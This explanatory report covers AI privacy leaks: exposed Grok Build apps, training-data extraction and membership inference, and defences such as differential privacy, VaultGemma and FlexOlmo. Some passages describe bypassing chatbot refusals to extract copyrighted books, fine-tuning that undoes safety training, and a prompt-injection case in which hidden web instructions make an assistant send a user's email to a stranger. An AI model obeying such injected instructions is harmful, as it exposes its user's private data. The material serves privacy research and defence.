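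Among the worst examples, one app held a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, and another held a briefing on an intensive care patient with her laboratory results. A timesheet app sent 18 passwords in plain text to every visitor's browser. Staff at SpaceX's AI unit and X had built 24 of the open apps, including a map of 594 sales accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency. Claroc showed that strangers could open these apps, but did not show that anyone else had done so.

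The main cause was a sharing setting on the publishing screen. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Grok Build* that a creator could share an app with anyone who had the link, with invited users or with nobody. In the paid account that Claroc tested, the link option was selected by default. Outsiders could find a link even if the creator sent it only to a few colleagues, which many people treat as private. Each app had its own web address, and when a browser looks up an address, the lookup can leave a record in databases that researchers and attackers search. Claroc found the apps this way, without an invitation.

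Claroc also built two test apps with invented data. It asked Grok to make one, a customer list, available only to a team of four. Grok added a Google sign-in page, but the app added anyone who signed in to the team before checking whether they were a member. A stranger could therefore read, change and delete the records. This fault is more troubling than the default setting because a creator who had asked for protection would believe the app had it. Claroc tested only its own apps in this way, so it is unclear how many others have the same fault.

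SpaceX's AI unit replied that apps stay private until their creators deliberately publish them, which takes several steps. Claroc accepts this but argues that extra steps don't help if the last screen has already selected everyone. The unit also said that its employees' accounts start with the most private setting. If so, the 24 staff apps may have become public because employees changed the setting, used other accounts or published before the safer default existed. A private default should reduce such leaks but will not prevent them on its own. ChatGPT started with its most private option when Claroc tested it.

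Claroc has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security services for AI-built apps and advertises them in its report. Le Monde Informatique's *Grok Build* (2026) gives the same totals but repeats Claroc's research without checking it independently. Claroc did explain its method openly, and SpaceX's AI unit took down all 24 staff apps, which supports the claim that they were real and open. As of November 12, there was no confirmation that the unit had secured the other apps.

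Other companies have had similar trouble. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) covers a May report by the security company RedAccess about apps built with several competing tools. A spokesperson for one of them, Base44, replied that the owners of two apps had deliberately made them public and that RedAccess had withheld the addresses needed to examine the rest. The objection is fair, because a public app is a leak only if its owner or the people it describes expected it to be private.

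Sharing features have similarly exposed conversations. Digital Journal's *Exposed* reports that more than 370,000 Grok chats became searchable because of a flaw in how the app shared them. Cornelißen draws a comparison with shared Claude chats that appeared in search engines in 2026. None of these leaks required a company to train on the data, but they could lead to training later. Programs that gather web text for training may collect a publicly accessible patient briefing, which could then enter another company's model without anyone there having decided to use medical records.

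A leak can also occur after training, when outsiders gain access to a model that a company built for its own use. In 2025 an xAI employee left a working access key in code on GitHub. The key gave access to several of the company's unreleased and private models, according to Krebs on Security (2025). GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said some of the models appeared to have been fine-tuned on SpaceX data and others on data from Tesla, Musk's car company. One model was named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04".

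If Fourrier is right, xAI was training on SpaceX's data well before Musk told employees about his plan, and before SpaceX owned xAI. Anyone with the key could query those models but could not open the files used to train them. How much a stranger could have learned about SpaceX depends on how much training data someone can extract by querying a model.

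## How a trained model can reveal its training data

Someone can extract training data only if the model has memorized it, and the chance of success rises with the number of queries.

### Why models store some examples

A model can get better at predicting text by learning patterns, such as that a postal code usually follows the name of a city. But no pattern predicts the last digits of a particular woman's phone number, so the model can only learn to predict those digits better by storing them. The training procedure treats private details like these the same way it treats useful facts.

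Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a way to separate storage from general learning. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. The number of bits the trained model has memorized about a text is

log₂(*p*<sub>trained</sub> / *p*<sub>reference</sub>),

where each *p* is the probability that a model gives to the text. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the reference model gives a ten-digit phone number one chance in 10 billion, and the trained model gives it one chance in two. The trained model has memorized about 32 bits, which is nearly the whole number.

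Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can only be learned by memorizing them. The models memorized at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data was added. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, too little for a full copy of the roughly 7 terabytes of text used to train one such model. But a phone number needs only about 33 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes has room for more than 800 million of them.

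The figure of 3.6 bits is only a rough guide. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a different setup. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. Longer training might have raised these figures, and random strings are not much like real documents.

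### Extraction, membership inference and repeated attempts

The usual test for verbatim memorization splits a training passage into a beginning and an ending. If the model is given the beginning and produces the ending word for word, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers often make each part 50 tokens long, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens by chance. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a model can sometimes produce the right ending without having memorized it. For example, Morris and colleagues point out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

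In membership inference, the tester already has the whole record and commonly checks whether the model predicts it unusually well. Researchers often score such tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen outside record. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, it scored 0.97 on a similar scale, although they could not extract any of the training text.

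A single attempt at extraction can miss text that the model would produce on another try, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the chance of success over many attempts. If one query returns a record with probability *p*, then *n* independent queries return it at least once with probability

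1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance per query | Chance of success within 1,000 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million |

Hayes and colleagues describe a passage that a model never produced when it always chose the most likely next token, because at one point the correct token was only the second most likely. When the model chose tokens with some randomness, it produced the passage 16.2% of the time.

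The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the person making them. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of recognizing the right answer. At one chance in 1,000, a stranger gets about 999 wrong answers for each correct one. These wrong answers protect a secret that nobody can check, such as a remark in a private meeting, but they do much less to protect a phone or credit card number, which the stranger can test.

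### What makes memorization more likely

Repetition matters most, but its effect varies with the circumstances. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on data that included invented records, each with a random four-digit code. They then hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities. A model that had learned nothing would typically rank it around 5,000th.

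Timing made a large difference. In one small model, codes that appeared eight times early in training typically ranked about 1,040th, while codes that appeared eight times near the end typically ranked about 90th. But in a larger model, the effect reversed under a common training schedule that makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights. Codes that appeared early then ranked about 23rd, while those that appeared late ranked about 4,000th, close to guesswork. Data seen late in training is therefore risky mainly if the model is still changing substantially at that point. Fine-tuning can create this situation because it starts changing the weights again after pretraining.

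How easily a model leaks one record also depends on the other records in its training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model that reads screenshots, then ranked each hidden code among 20,000 candidates. Codes that appeared only once in the training data typically ranked about 1,160th. When the researchers added other invented records that appeared 8 or 16 times, the codes seen once rose to about 160th. A developer who tests for leaks with a few planted records could therefore underestimate the risk to real ones.

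A model is also more likely to memorize what it can't work out from the surrounding text. When the user's message contained the code, the model learned to copy it into the answer and showed almost no sign of remembering it, even after 64 appearances. When the message left the code out, the typical code ranked first after 16 appearances. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes a model on customer service replies may expose little if each reply only repeats a phone number from the customer's message, but it would risk more if employees had looked up the number elsewhere. This protection probably doesn't extend to pretraining, where the model is trained to predict the customer's message as well as the reply.

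A model has to store unusual information to predict it, but has fewer chances to store it if the information appears only once.

Larger models memorize more of their training data. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested models of four sizes, all trained on the same public text, for email addresses and phone numbers from 500 documents. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, revealed these details for 5.6% of the documents, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, for 16.6%. A model's design also matters. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that fill in missing words in any order leak much less personal information than models that write from left to right, as most chatbots do.

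### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some were rare or sensitive, according to Luo and colleagues. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal training text despite its safety training. Their longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered far more.

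Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
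| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok began reproducing the book when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and all four models failed to continue it. This makes it very unlikely that the models were simply good at guessing how novels go.

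The results don't show which company's models memorize most, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its guardrails, since it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Most attempts on other books yielded 10% of the text or less, although Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

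OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested claims of this kind on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced very little of 81 copyrighted books, and never more than 26 words in a row. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced long passages from books by other authors, some more than 460 words long, although the prompts only described the plot.

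The models can't have learned those passages from Murakami's novels, so they must have stored the text earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on new machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

The headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, needs some care because it counts every run of at least five matching words, collected over 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on other authors' books, 77% of the matching text came from runs of only five to nine words. Some individual results are much stronger. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words.

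Fine-tuning may also make a model reproduce text from confidential files it was trained on, if the company relies on refusals to protect them. Customers can fine-tune some commercial models through the developer's own service, so the risk extends beyond models with open weights.

### Famous books and private records

The Harry Potter results are weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a private email, because people have copied and quoted the book all over the web, so a model may see the same sentences many times. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily.

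Maricato's results show that the risk can fall sharply for less familiar text. One test measured how much of a document's continuation a model could reproduce, comparing documents it had trained on with similar ones it had not. For computer code, which programmers copy constantly, the model recovered an average of 71% of the continuation for documents it had trained on and 27% for the others. For Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers, the difference was less than two percentage points, so the model had apparently memorized little ordinary prose word for word.

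Short personal details were easier to recover. Each of the 500 documents in Maricato's other test contained a real email address or phone number. The model received the text just before the address or number and had 32 attempts to produce it. Maricato counted a leak only if the model gave the exact address or number and did not also give it after unrelated text, which excluded details the model would produce regardless of the prompt. The largest model leaked 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. The overall leak rate was 36% for documents containing code or similar material and 12% for ordinary prose.

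Even this test doesn't measure the risk to a record that appears only once. The control excluded details that the model produced in any context, but not details that appeared in several similar documents. An attacker would also need the text just before the secret. A stranger seldom has that, though a former colleague or someone with a redacted copy of the document might.

### Fine-tuning on a small private collection

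A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files may face a greater risk that the model will reveal them. Each record makes up a larger share of a small collection, training may go through the collection several times, and fine-tuning comes after pretraining. The same people also tend to appear repeatedly in the files.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned four models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, among which they planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. Of the details that appeared ten times, Gemma-2-2B revealed 88%, LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed 64%, and Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none. But with 50 copies, Gemma-3-1B revealed 62%. The fourth model, whose developers had used differential privacy in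 pretraining, revealed 46%.

Different details appeared at each level of repetition, so some might have been easier to memorize than others. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at every level.

| Copies in the training data | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

In the main experiments, the models went through the data three times, so ten copies meant thirty exposures. The test was also harsher than most real uses, because part of the training taught the models to find and repeat personal information. Larger models might reveal more, since the larger models in Maricato's tests leaked more details from the same documents.

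Office records can easily contain ten copies of the same text. A work email often ends with the sender's name and phone number, and a reply often quotes the whole message it answers, so a confidential sentence that somebody typed once may appear a dozen times in the archive. This repetition could affect SpaceX's plan to train Grok on staff communications, as well as any purchase of a failed startup's messages. Removing duplicates would require finding repeated passages in emails that otherwise differ.

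Models trained on genetic data can sometimes reveal a sequence that appears only once in the training set. For *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models that process DNA as if it were text. They planted 100 random DNA sequences in each small training set, repeating each one between 1 and 20 times. A simple model revealed 8–12% of the sequences planted once and 88–100% of those planted 20 times. Evo, by far the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, revealed every planted sequence in three of the four datasets, including those planted only once. DNABERT-2 revealed only about 12–15%, regardless of how often the sequences were repeated.

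These conditions strongly favored memorization. The planted copies totaled 900, alongside only 1,000 ordinary sequences, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that planted records can make one another easier to memorize. The ordinary sequences came from computer-generated data, bacteria, yeast and a public benchmark, so the experiment did not recover any patient's DNA. Random sequences also differ from human genomes, which are mostly the same from person to person. Still, a leak of someone's DNA would be unusually serious, because people cannot change their DNA and it also reveals information about their relatives.

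### Why membership inference often fails

Sceptics have good evidence that membership inference rarely works on large pretrained models. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored about 96% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million short passages. With 171 million passages, the score fell to about 55%, where guessing would score 50%. They calculate that today's models train on so much text for their size that the standard attack should do no better than guessing on a typical passage.

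Some of the apparent successes were illusions. Maricato examined a popular test that treats Wikipedia articles from before a model's training ended as training data and later articles as outside documents. A simple program that looked only at the words in each article, without using the model, achieved an AUC of 0.97 by detecting differences between older and newer articles. On a fairer test, with training and outside documents from the same collection, the program scored 0.65, and adding information from the model did not improve its score significantly.

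The evidence from fine-tuned models is mixed. Nemecek and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 for their DNA models, which is well above chance but too low to be sure about any one person. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned models on medical sentences in four languages and identified training members with only 50–59% accuracy. However, they had trained those models to sort sentences by length, which does little to make a model memorize what a sentence says.

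A few people's records may be much more exposed than the rest, even when attacks work poorly on average. Maricato's models leaked exact email addresses even though membership inference revealed almost nothing about the documents overall. He also cites a 2026 study of medical AI in which attacks were close to guesswork on average but some patients were highly vulnerable.

Membership inference does not reliably show which secrets a model will leak. Noor and colleagues found that one method could distinguish training records from outside records with an AUC above 0.96 in several models. When they used it to predict which planted details they could extract, its AUC was only 0.54. A company that wants to know whether its model will reveal customers' phone numbers has to try to extract them.

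### Whether memorization is the main privacy problem

Some privacy researchers think this line of work gets too much attention. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that people face more immediate threats from how companies collect data and how models use it.

A model can infer personal details it was not given. For example, it may be able to use the background of a holiday photograph to work out where it was taken, even if the person who posted it didn't name the place. A model with web search can also gather scattered public details about a person. In one example, ChatGPT found the name of somebody's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Such a detail can be a security risk because some websites ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten a password.

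Connected tools create another risk. If an assistant can read a man's email and browse the web, a malicious web page could contain hidden instructions to send his messages to a stranger. If the assistant follows them, his email leaks even though no model trained on it. Differential privacy during training would not help, since the assistant reads the messages directly from his inbox.

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% covered inferred traits, leaks through agents, and the gathering of scattered information. These figures show that researchers have neglected some problems, but they don't measure how much harm each problem causes. Because the 92% combines two subjects, we can't tell from it how many papers were about memorization alone.

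The recent leaks at Meta and SpaceX's AI unit support their argument, because none of them required a model to memorize anything. Extraction experiments mostly show what researchers can recover when they try. There is much less evidence of criminals using these methods against ordinary people.

But memorization is harder to undo than most other leaks. Meta could close access to its database tables, and the owner of an open app can make it private. A developer that finds a patient's details in a model's weights may have to retrain the model. If it has already published the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

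## Ways to protect sensitive training data and what they cost

Developers have good tools for training safely on sensitive data when a model needs only patterns that run through many people's records, such as how doctors write a discharge letter. The tools work much less well when the model has to learn particular facts, because nothing in training separates useful rare facts from private ones.

### Cleaning the data first

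The simplest protection is to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. Software finds details with a fixed format, such as card numbers, fairly reliably. But a sentence can identify someone without any of these details, as when a hospital record describes "the mayor's daughter, admitted after Tuesday's crash". *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which attackers used the surrounding text to reconstruct redacted details with high accuracy. A hospital could also delete ages, dates and places, but a medical model may need these to learn how a disease develops.

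Removing duplicates reduces one of the main causes of memorization. The repetition tests by Noor and colleagues suggest that a company could expect far fewer leaks if it cut ten copies of a detail to one, provided its software found them all.

Developers can also make the model skip randomly chosen words during training, so that it is never trained to reproduce a whole passage. Segal and colleagues note that this method and removing duplicates both reduce word-for-word copying, but neither guarantees protection. A new attack may recover text that earlier attacks missed.

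### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against every attack on the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a developer could train a model on a dataset *D* and again on *D*′, which differs from *D* in one record. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many slightly different models. Let *M* be the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The standard definition, which Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, requires that

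Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can increase the likelihood of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

An attacker might think there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company trained on a certain woman's record. If ε = 2, and ignoring δ, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise those odds above *e*<sup>2</sup> to 1, or about 7.39 to 1. The attacker's estimate can therefore rise to at most 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. This ceiling depends on both ε and what the attacker believed beforehand.

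| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are worst cases, and most real attackers would learn much less. But the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak, so a company's claim to use "differential privacy" means almost nothing unless it also states the value of ε.

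The promise also covers only what the model reveals because one person's record was in the training data. If a model learns from thousands of patients' records that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can use that against a smoker whether or not her record was included.

### How training enforces the limit

In ordinary training, the software calculates how each example would adjust the model's weights, averages these adjustments over a batch of examples and applies the result. DP-SGD, the usual private version, first clips each example's adjustment to a maximum size, *C*. If *C* is 1, an adjustment of size 5 shrinks to 1, while one of size 0.5 stays as it is. An unusual record therefore can't change the model much more than an ordinary one.

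Next, the software adds random noise, large enough to obscure whether any one example was in the batch. For a batch of *B* examples, the update is

(1 / *B*) × (sum of the clipped adjustments + noise).

The noise has a typical size of σ*C*, where the developer chooses σ. It doesn't have to grow with the batch, so a larger batch reduces its relative effect. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computing power.

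Finally, the developer tracks the privacy budget. Each update can reveal a little more about the data, so accounting software calculates the total privacy loss. The developer chooses the noise and the number of updates to keep this total within the promised ε and δ. Picking each batch at random helps because an attacker can't know which updates used a particular record.

Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without added noise. With clipping alone, LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed at least half of the planted details only once the training data contained 50 copies of each, compared with 10 in ordinary training. For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold rose only from 10 copies to 20. When the researchers also added noise (ε = 5), none of their four models revealed any planted details, even with 50 copies.

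One of the models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, suffered a severe loss of accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 76% at sorting news articles by topic, and from 80% to 47% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%. A company might accept the first loss, but the second makes the model nearly useless for that task.

The noise protected the details far better than the guarantee required, at least against the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. With ε = 5, the guarantee allows an attacker to become up to 99.3% certain about a single copy.

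Marek and colleagues found more leakage when they tested membership inference instead. They compared each fine-tuned model with a second one trained on other text from the same private collection. Without differential privacy, the attack was almost perfect. With ε = 8, its average AUC was 0.73 for private text that differed from the pretraining data and 0.78 for text that resembled it. The averages fell to 0.51 and 0.55, close to guessing, when they compared the fine-tuned model only with the public model it came from. An attacker who has similar files, such as a former employee, may therefore be a greater threat than one who doesn't.

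Those attack scores may be somewhat too high. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee should limit the AUC to about 0.525, yet Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64. They chose the attack settings that gave the best score, which could explain part of the excess.

### Protecting a passage or a person

A guarantee for each passage is much weaker than a guarantee for each person. If a person's information appears in *k* passages, the combined limit is roughly *k* × ε. With ε = 2, the attacker's highest possible certainty rises from 88% for one passage to 98% for two and 99.995% for five. For an employee who wrote 5,000 emails, the formal guarantee is worthless.

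*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines treating all of one user's records as a single unit, so that the same ε covers everything the user contributed. This is harder because a company with 200 employees and a million emails has 200 units to hide instead of a million. Each employee's emails make up a large share of the data, so the noise needed to hide them would also hide much of what the model was meant to learn. The problem is smaller for a chatbot with millions of users, because each user contributes a much smaller share of the data.

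Even this protects the people who wrote the records more than the people described in them. If a dozen colleagues write emails about one man's illness, removing any one colleague's emails still leaves the other eleven colleagues' emails about it.

### VaultGemma and the price of privacy

Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google blog post titled *VaultGemma*, call it the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report, by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), describes training on 2,048 chips for 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences on average.

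| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Gemma 3 is a Google model of the same size as VaultGemma but trained without privacy protection, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older design and data of Gemma 2.

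The gap is widest on trivia, as expected from the method. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. This helps keep a patient's diagnosis private, but it also means the model can miss a rare side effect of a drug.

Models with such gaps tend to fill them with false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against the real Wikipedia articles. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those by Gemma-2-2B, which was trained on the same data but is twice as large. The largest GPT-2 model scored 39.1%, even though it came out before those articles existed.

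The losses were smaller in fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the science articles raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 52.1% to 56.1%. Private fine-tuning with a loose ε of 16 raised it to 53.6%, only about a third of that gain, but the model did not lose what it had learned in pretraining. This favors using public text for general knowledge and private fine-tuning for a narrow task, such as matching the style of a hospital's letters.

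Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in total during training. The experiment used only a handful of facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset would have reduced the effect of the noise. Still, differential privacy is unlikely to suit a company that wants a model to recall individual contracts.

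Google tested VaultGemma for memorization with about a million training passages and detected none. Diwan, Wang and Alabi thought random passages were too easy a test. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, they used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for an ordinary Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for Gemma-2-2B.

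Both results can be right, because VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each copy of a passage separately, and Google repeated some documents up to seven times to favor its better sources. But outsiders can't see exactly which text Google trained VaultGemma on or how often it appeared. Diwan and colleagues also got real people's details in 2 of 200 answers to prompts asking for contact information, but a common name paired with a plausible employer could match someone by chance.

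### Newer protection for fine-tuned models

*JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for differential privacy, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way for internal use. It also warns that outside developers may find the method hard to add correctly to existing training software. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, May 2026) still described the gap in usefulness between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. Dong's method narrows the gap by training only selected parts of the model, which are chosen with artificial text so that the choice doesn't keep using up the privacy budget.

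Segal and colleagues limit what a model can output instead of adding noise to its training. Their method combines two models, perhaps trained on different files, and requires that at least one has not memorized the secret. Suppose the next digit of a phone number is 0. One model has memorized this and gives 0 a probability of 91%, while the other gives every digit 10%. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to total 100%, which leaves 0 with 53%. The new method compares how much more likely each digit is than the alternatives under each model, which lowers 0 to 15%.

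The difference grows quickly over all ten digits of a number. If the same percentages applied to each digit, the first model would produce the full number 39% of the time, the older combination about once in 600 attempts, and the new one about once in 190 million.

The method also resets most of the remaining probabilities to those of the original public model, keeping only the few changes that matter most. Segal and colleagues report strong protection with no observable loss of quality. But the company has to run several models to produce one answer, and a secret that both fine-tuned models have memorized can still appear in that answer. Anyone who obtains the weights can bypass the protection, so the method suits a model that stays on the company's servers.

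### Removing data after training

Unlearning, which tries to remove specific data from a model after training, often only hides the knowledge, and later fine-tuning can bring it back. If it worked reliably, it would be the most convenient protection, because a company could train first and delete a person's data when they complained.

It is also hard to verify. A company can show that its own prompts no longer produce a phone number, but an attacker may find another prompt that does. Someone who saved the older model can compare it with the new one, and the differences may point to what the company wanted to hide.

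The dependable way to delete a record from a model is to retrain without it, which can mean repeating months of work for one complaint. A developer can reduce that work by splitting the data and training a separate part of the model on each portion, so that only the part that used the record has to be retrained. The developer has to plan for this before training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

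### Keeping data and models apart

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, built on this idea in FlexOlmo, which it released in July 2025. FlexOlmo lets several organizations contribute to one model without sharing their documents. Each organization starts from the same public model and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own computers. The shared parts stay frozen during this training, so every expert learns to work with the same public model. Each organization then hands over its expert's weights, and Ai2 combines the experts. In the combined model, a component called a router selects which experts to use for each token.

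An owner can later withdraw its expert. No other part of the model was trained on the owner's documents, so removing the expert removes their influence without retraining. This is much more reliable than unlearning, but it doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

Ai2 tested versions with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the experts improved performance by an average of 41% relative to the public model. The data came from collections Ai2 chose as stand-ins for closed archives, so the tests do not show how the system would handle a real hospital's files.

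FlexOlmo protects documents better than the information in them. The files never leave the owner's computers, so the owner avoids the kind of storage failure that exposed Meta's recordings. But the owner's expert may have memorized some of the documents, and anyone who can query the combined model can try to extract them. An owner could train its expert with differential privacy, with the usual loss of accuracy.

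Training a separate model for each customer protects only against leaks between customers. A provider can train a small adapter on one bank's files and load it only for that bank's staff. Another bank's customers then can't extract the first bank's secrets, unless the provider loads the adapter for the wrong users or someone steals it. The provider gives up using the bank's data to improve its general model, which may be why it wanted the data. Customers with zero data retention would have to make an exception to use this approach.

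A separate model also doesn't protect a customer's employees from one another. If the bank includes personnel files in the training data, a junior clerk may be able to extract the chief executive's salary.

### Training on classified files

The same problem is much more serious in a military. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already read classified files to answer questions, but according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, this was the first known sign that companies such as OpenAI or xAI might train language models on such files. Training could embed information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models' weights.

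The benefit of training a model on classified data is that it could draw on past operations that never became public. A defense official described several safeguards. The training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before any training on classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

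These measures address theft and misuse by the company, but they do much less to keep the model's intended users from seeing information they aren't cleared to see. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that a model shared by the whole department could give staff such information.

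A filing system can check a person's clearance each time they open a document, but a model's weights don't record who is allowed to know each fact it learned. Neither a system prompt nor refusal training can reliably make the model withhold secrets from certain users. A model might also combine several harmless details into a conclusion that is itself secret, and a filter that looks for sentences from classified reports would miss it.

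Differential privacy is a poor fit here. It could hide a source mentioned in only one report, but not an operation described in hundreds. It would also suppress many of the rare, exact facts that make intelligence useful, and the model might invent others in their place. An analyst who acts on an invented troop movement could do more harm than one who gets no answer.

The safest rule is to let people use a model only if they have clearance for everything in its training data. This works for a small team with the same access, but becomes expensive when people have different combinations of access, because each combination needs its own model and ten restricted programs allow more than 1,000 combinations. A modular design like FlexOlmo's would need only ten experts, one for each program, and the system could load the ones each user is cleared for. But Ai2 did not design FlexOlmo to guard state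 secrets, and the military would have to keep each program's files strictly separate during training.

For many tasks, the Pentagon could avoid the problem by continuing to let models read classified files without training on them. The system can check the user's clearance before it gives the model a document, and officials can withdraw the document later. The model would answer less fluently about subjects it wasn't trained on. It could also still mishandle a document it is allowed to read, but a mistake in one conversation is easier to contain than classified information stored in the model's weights.

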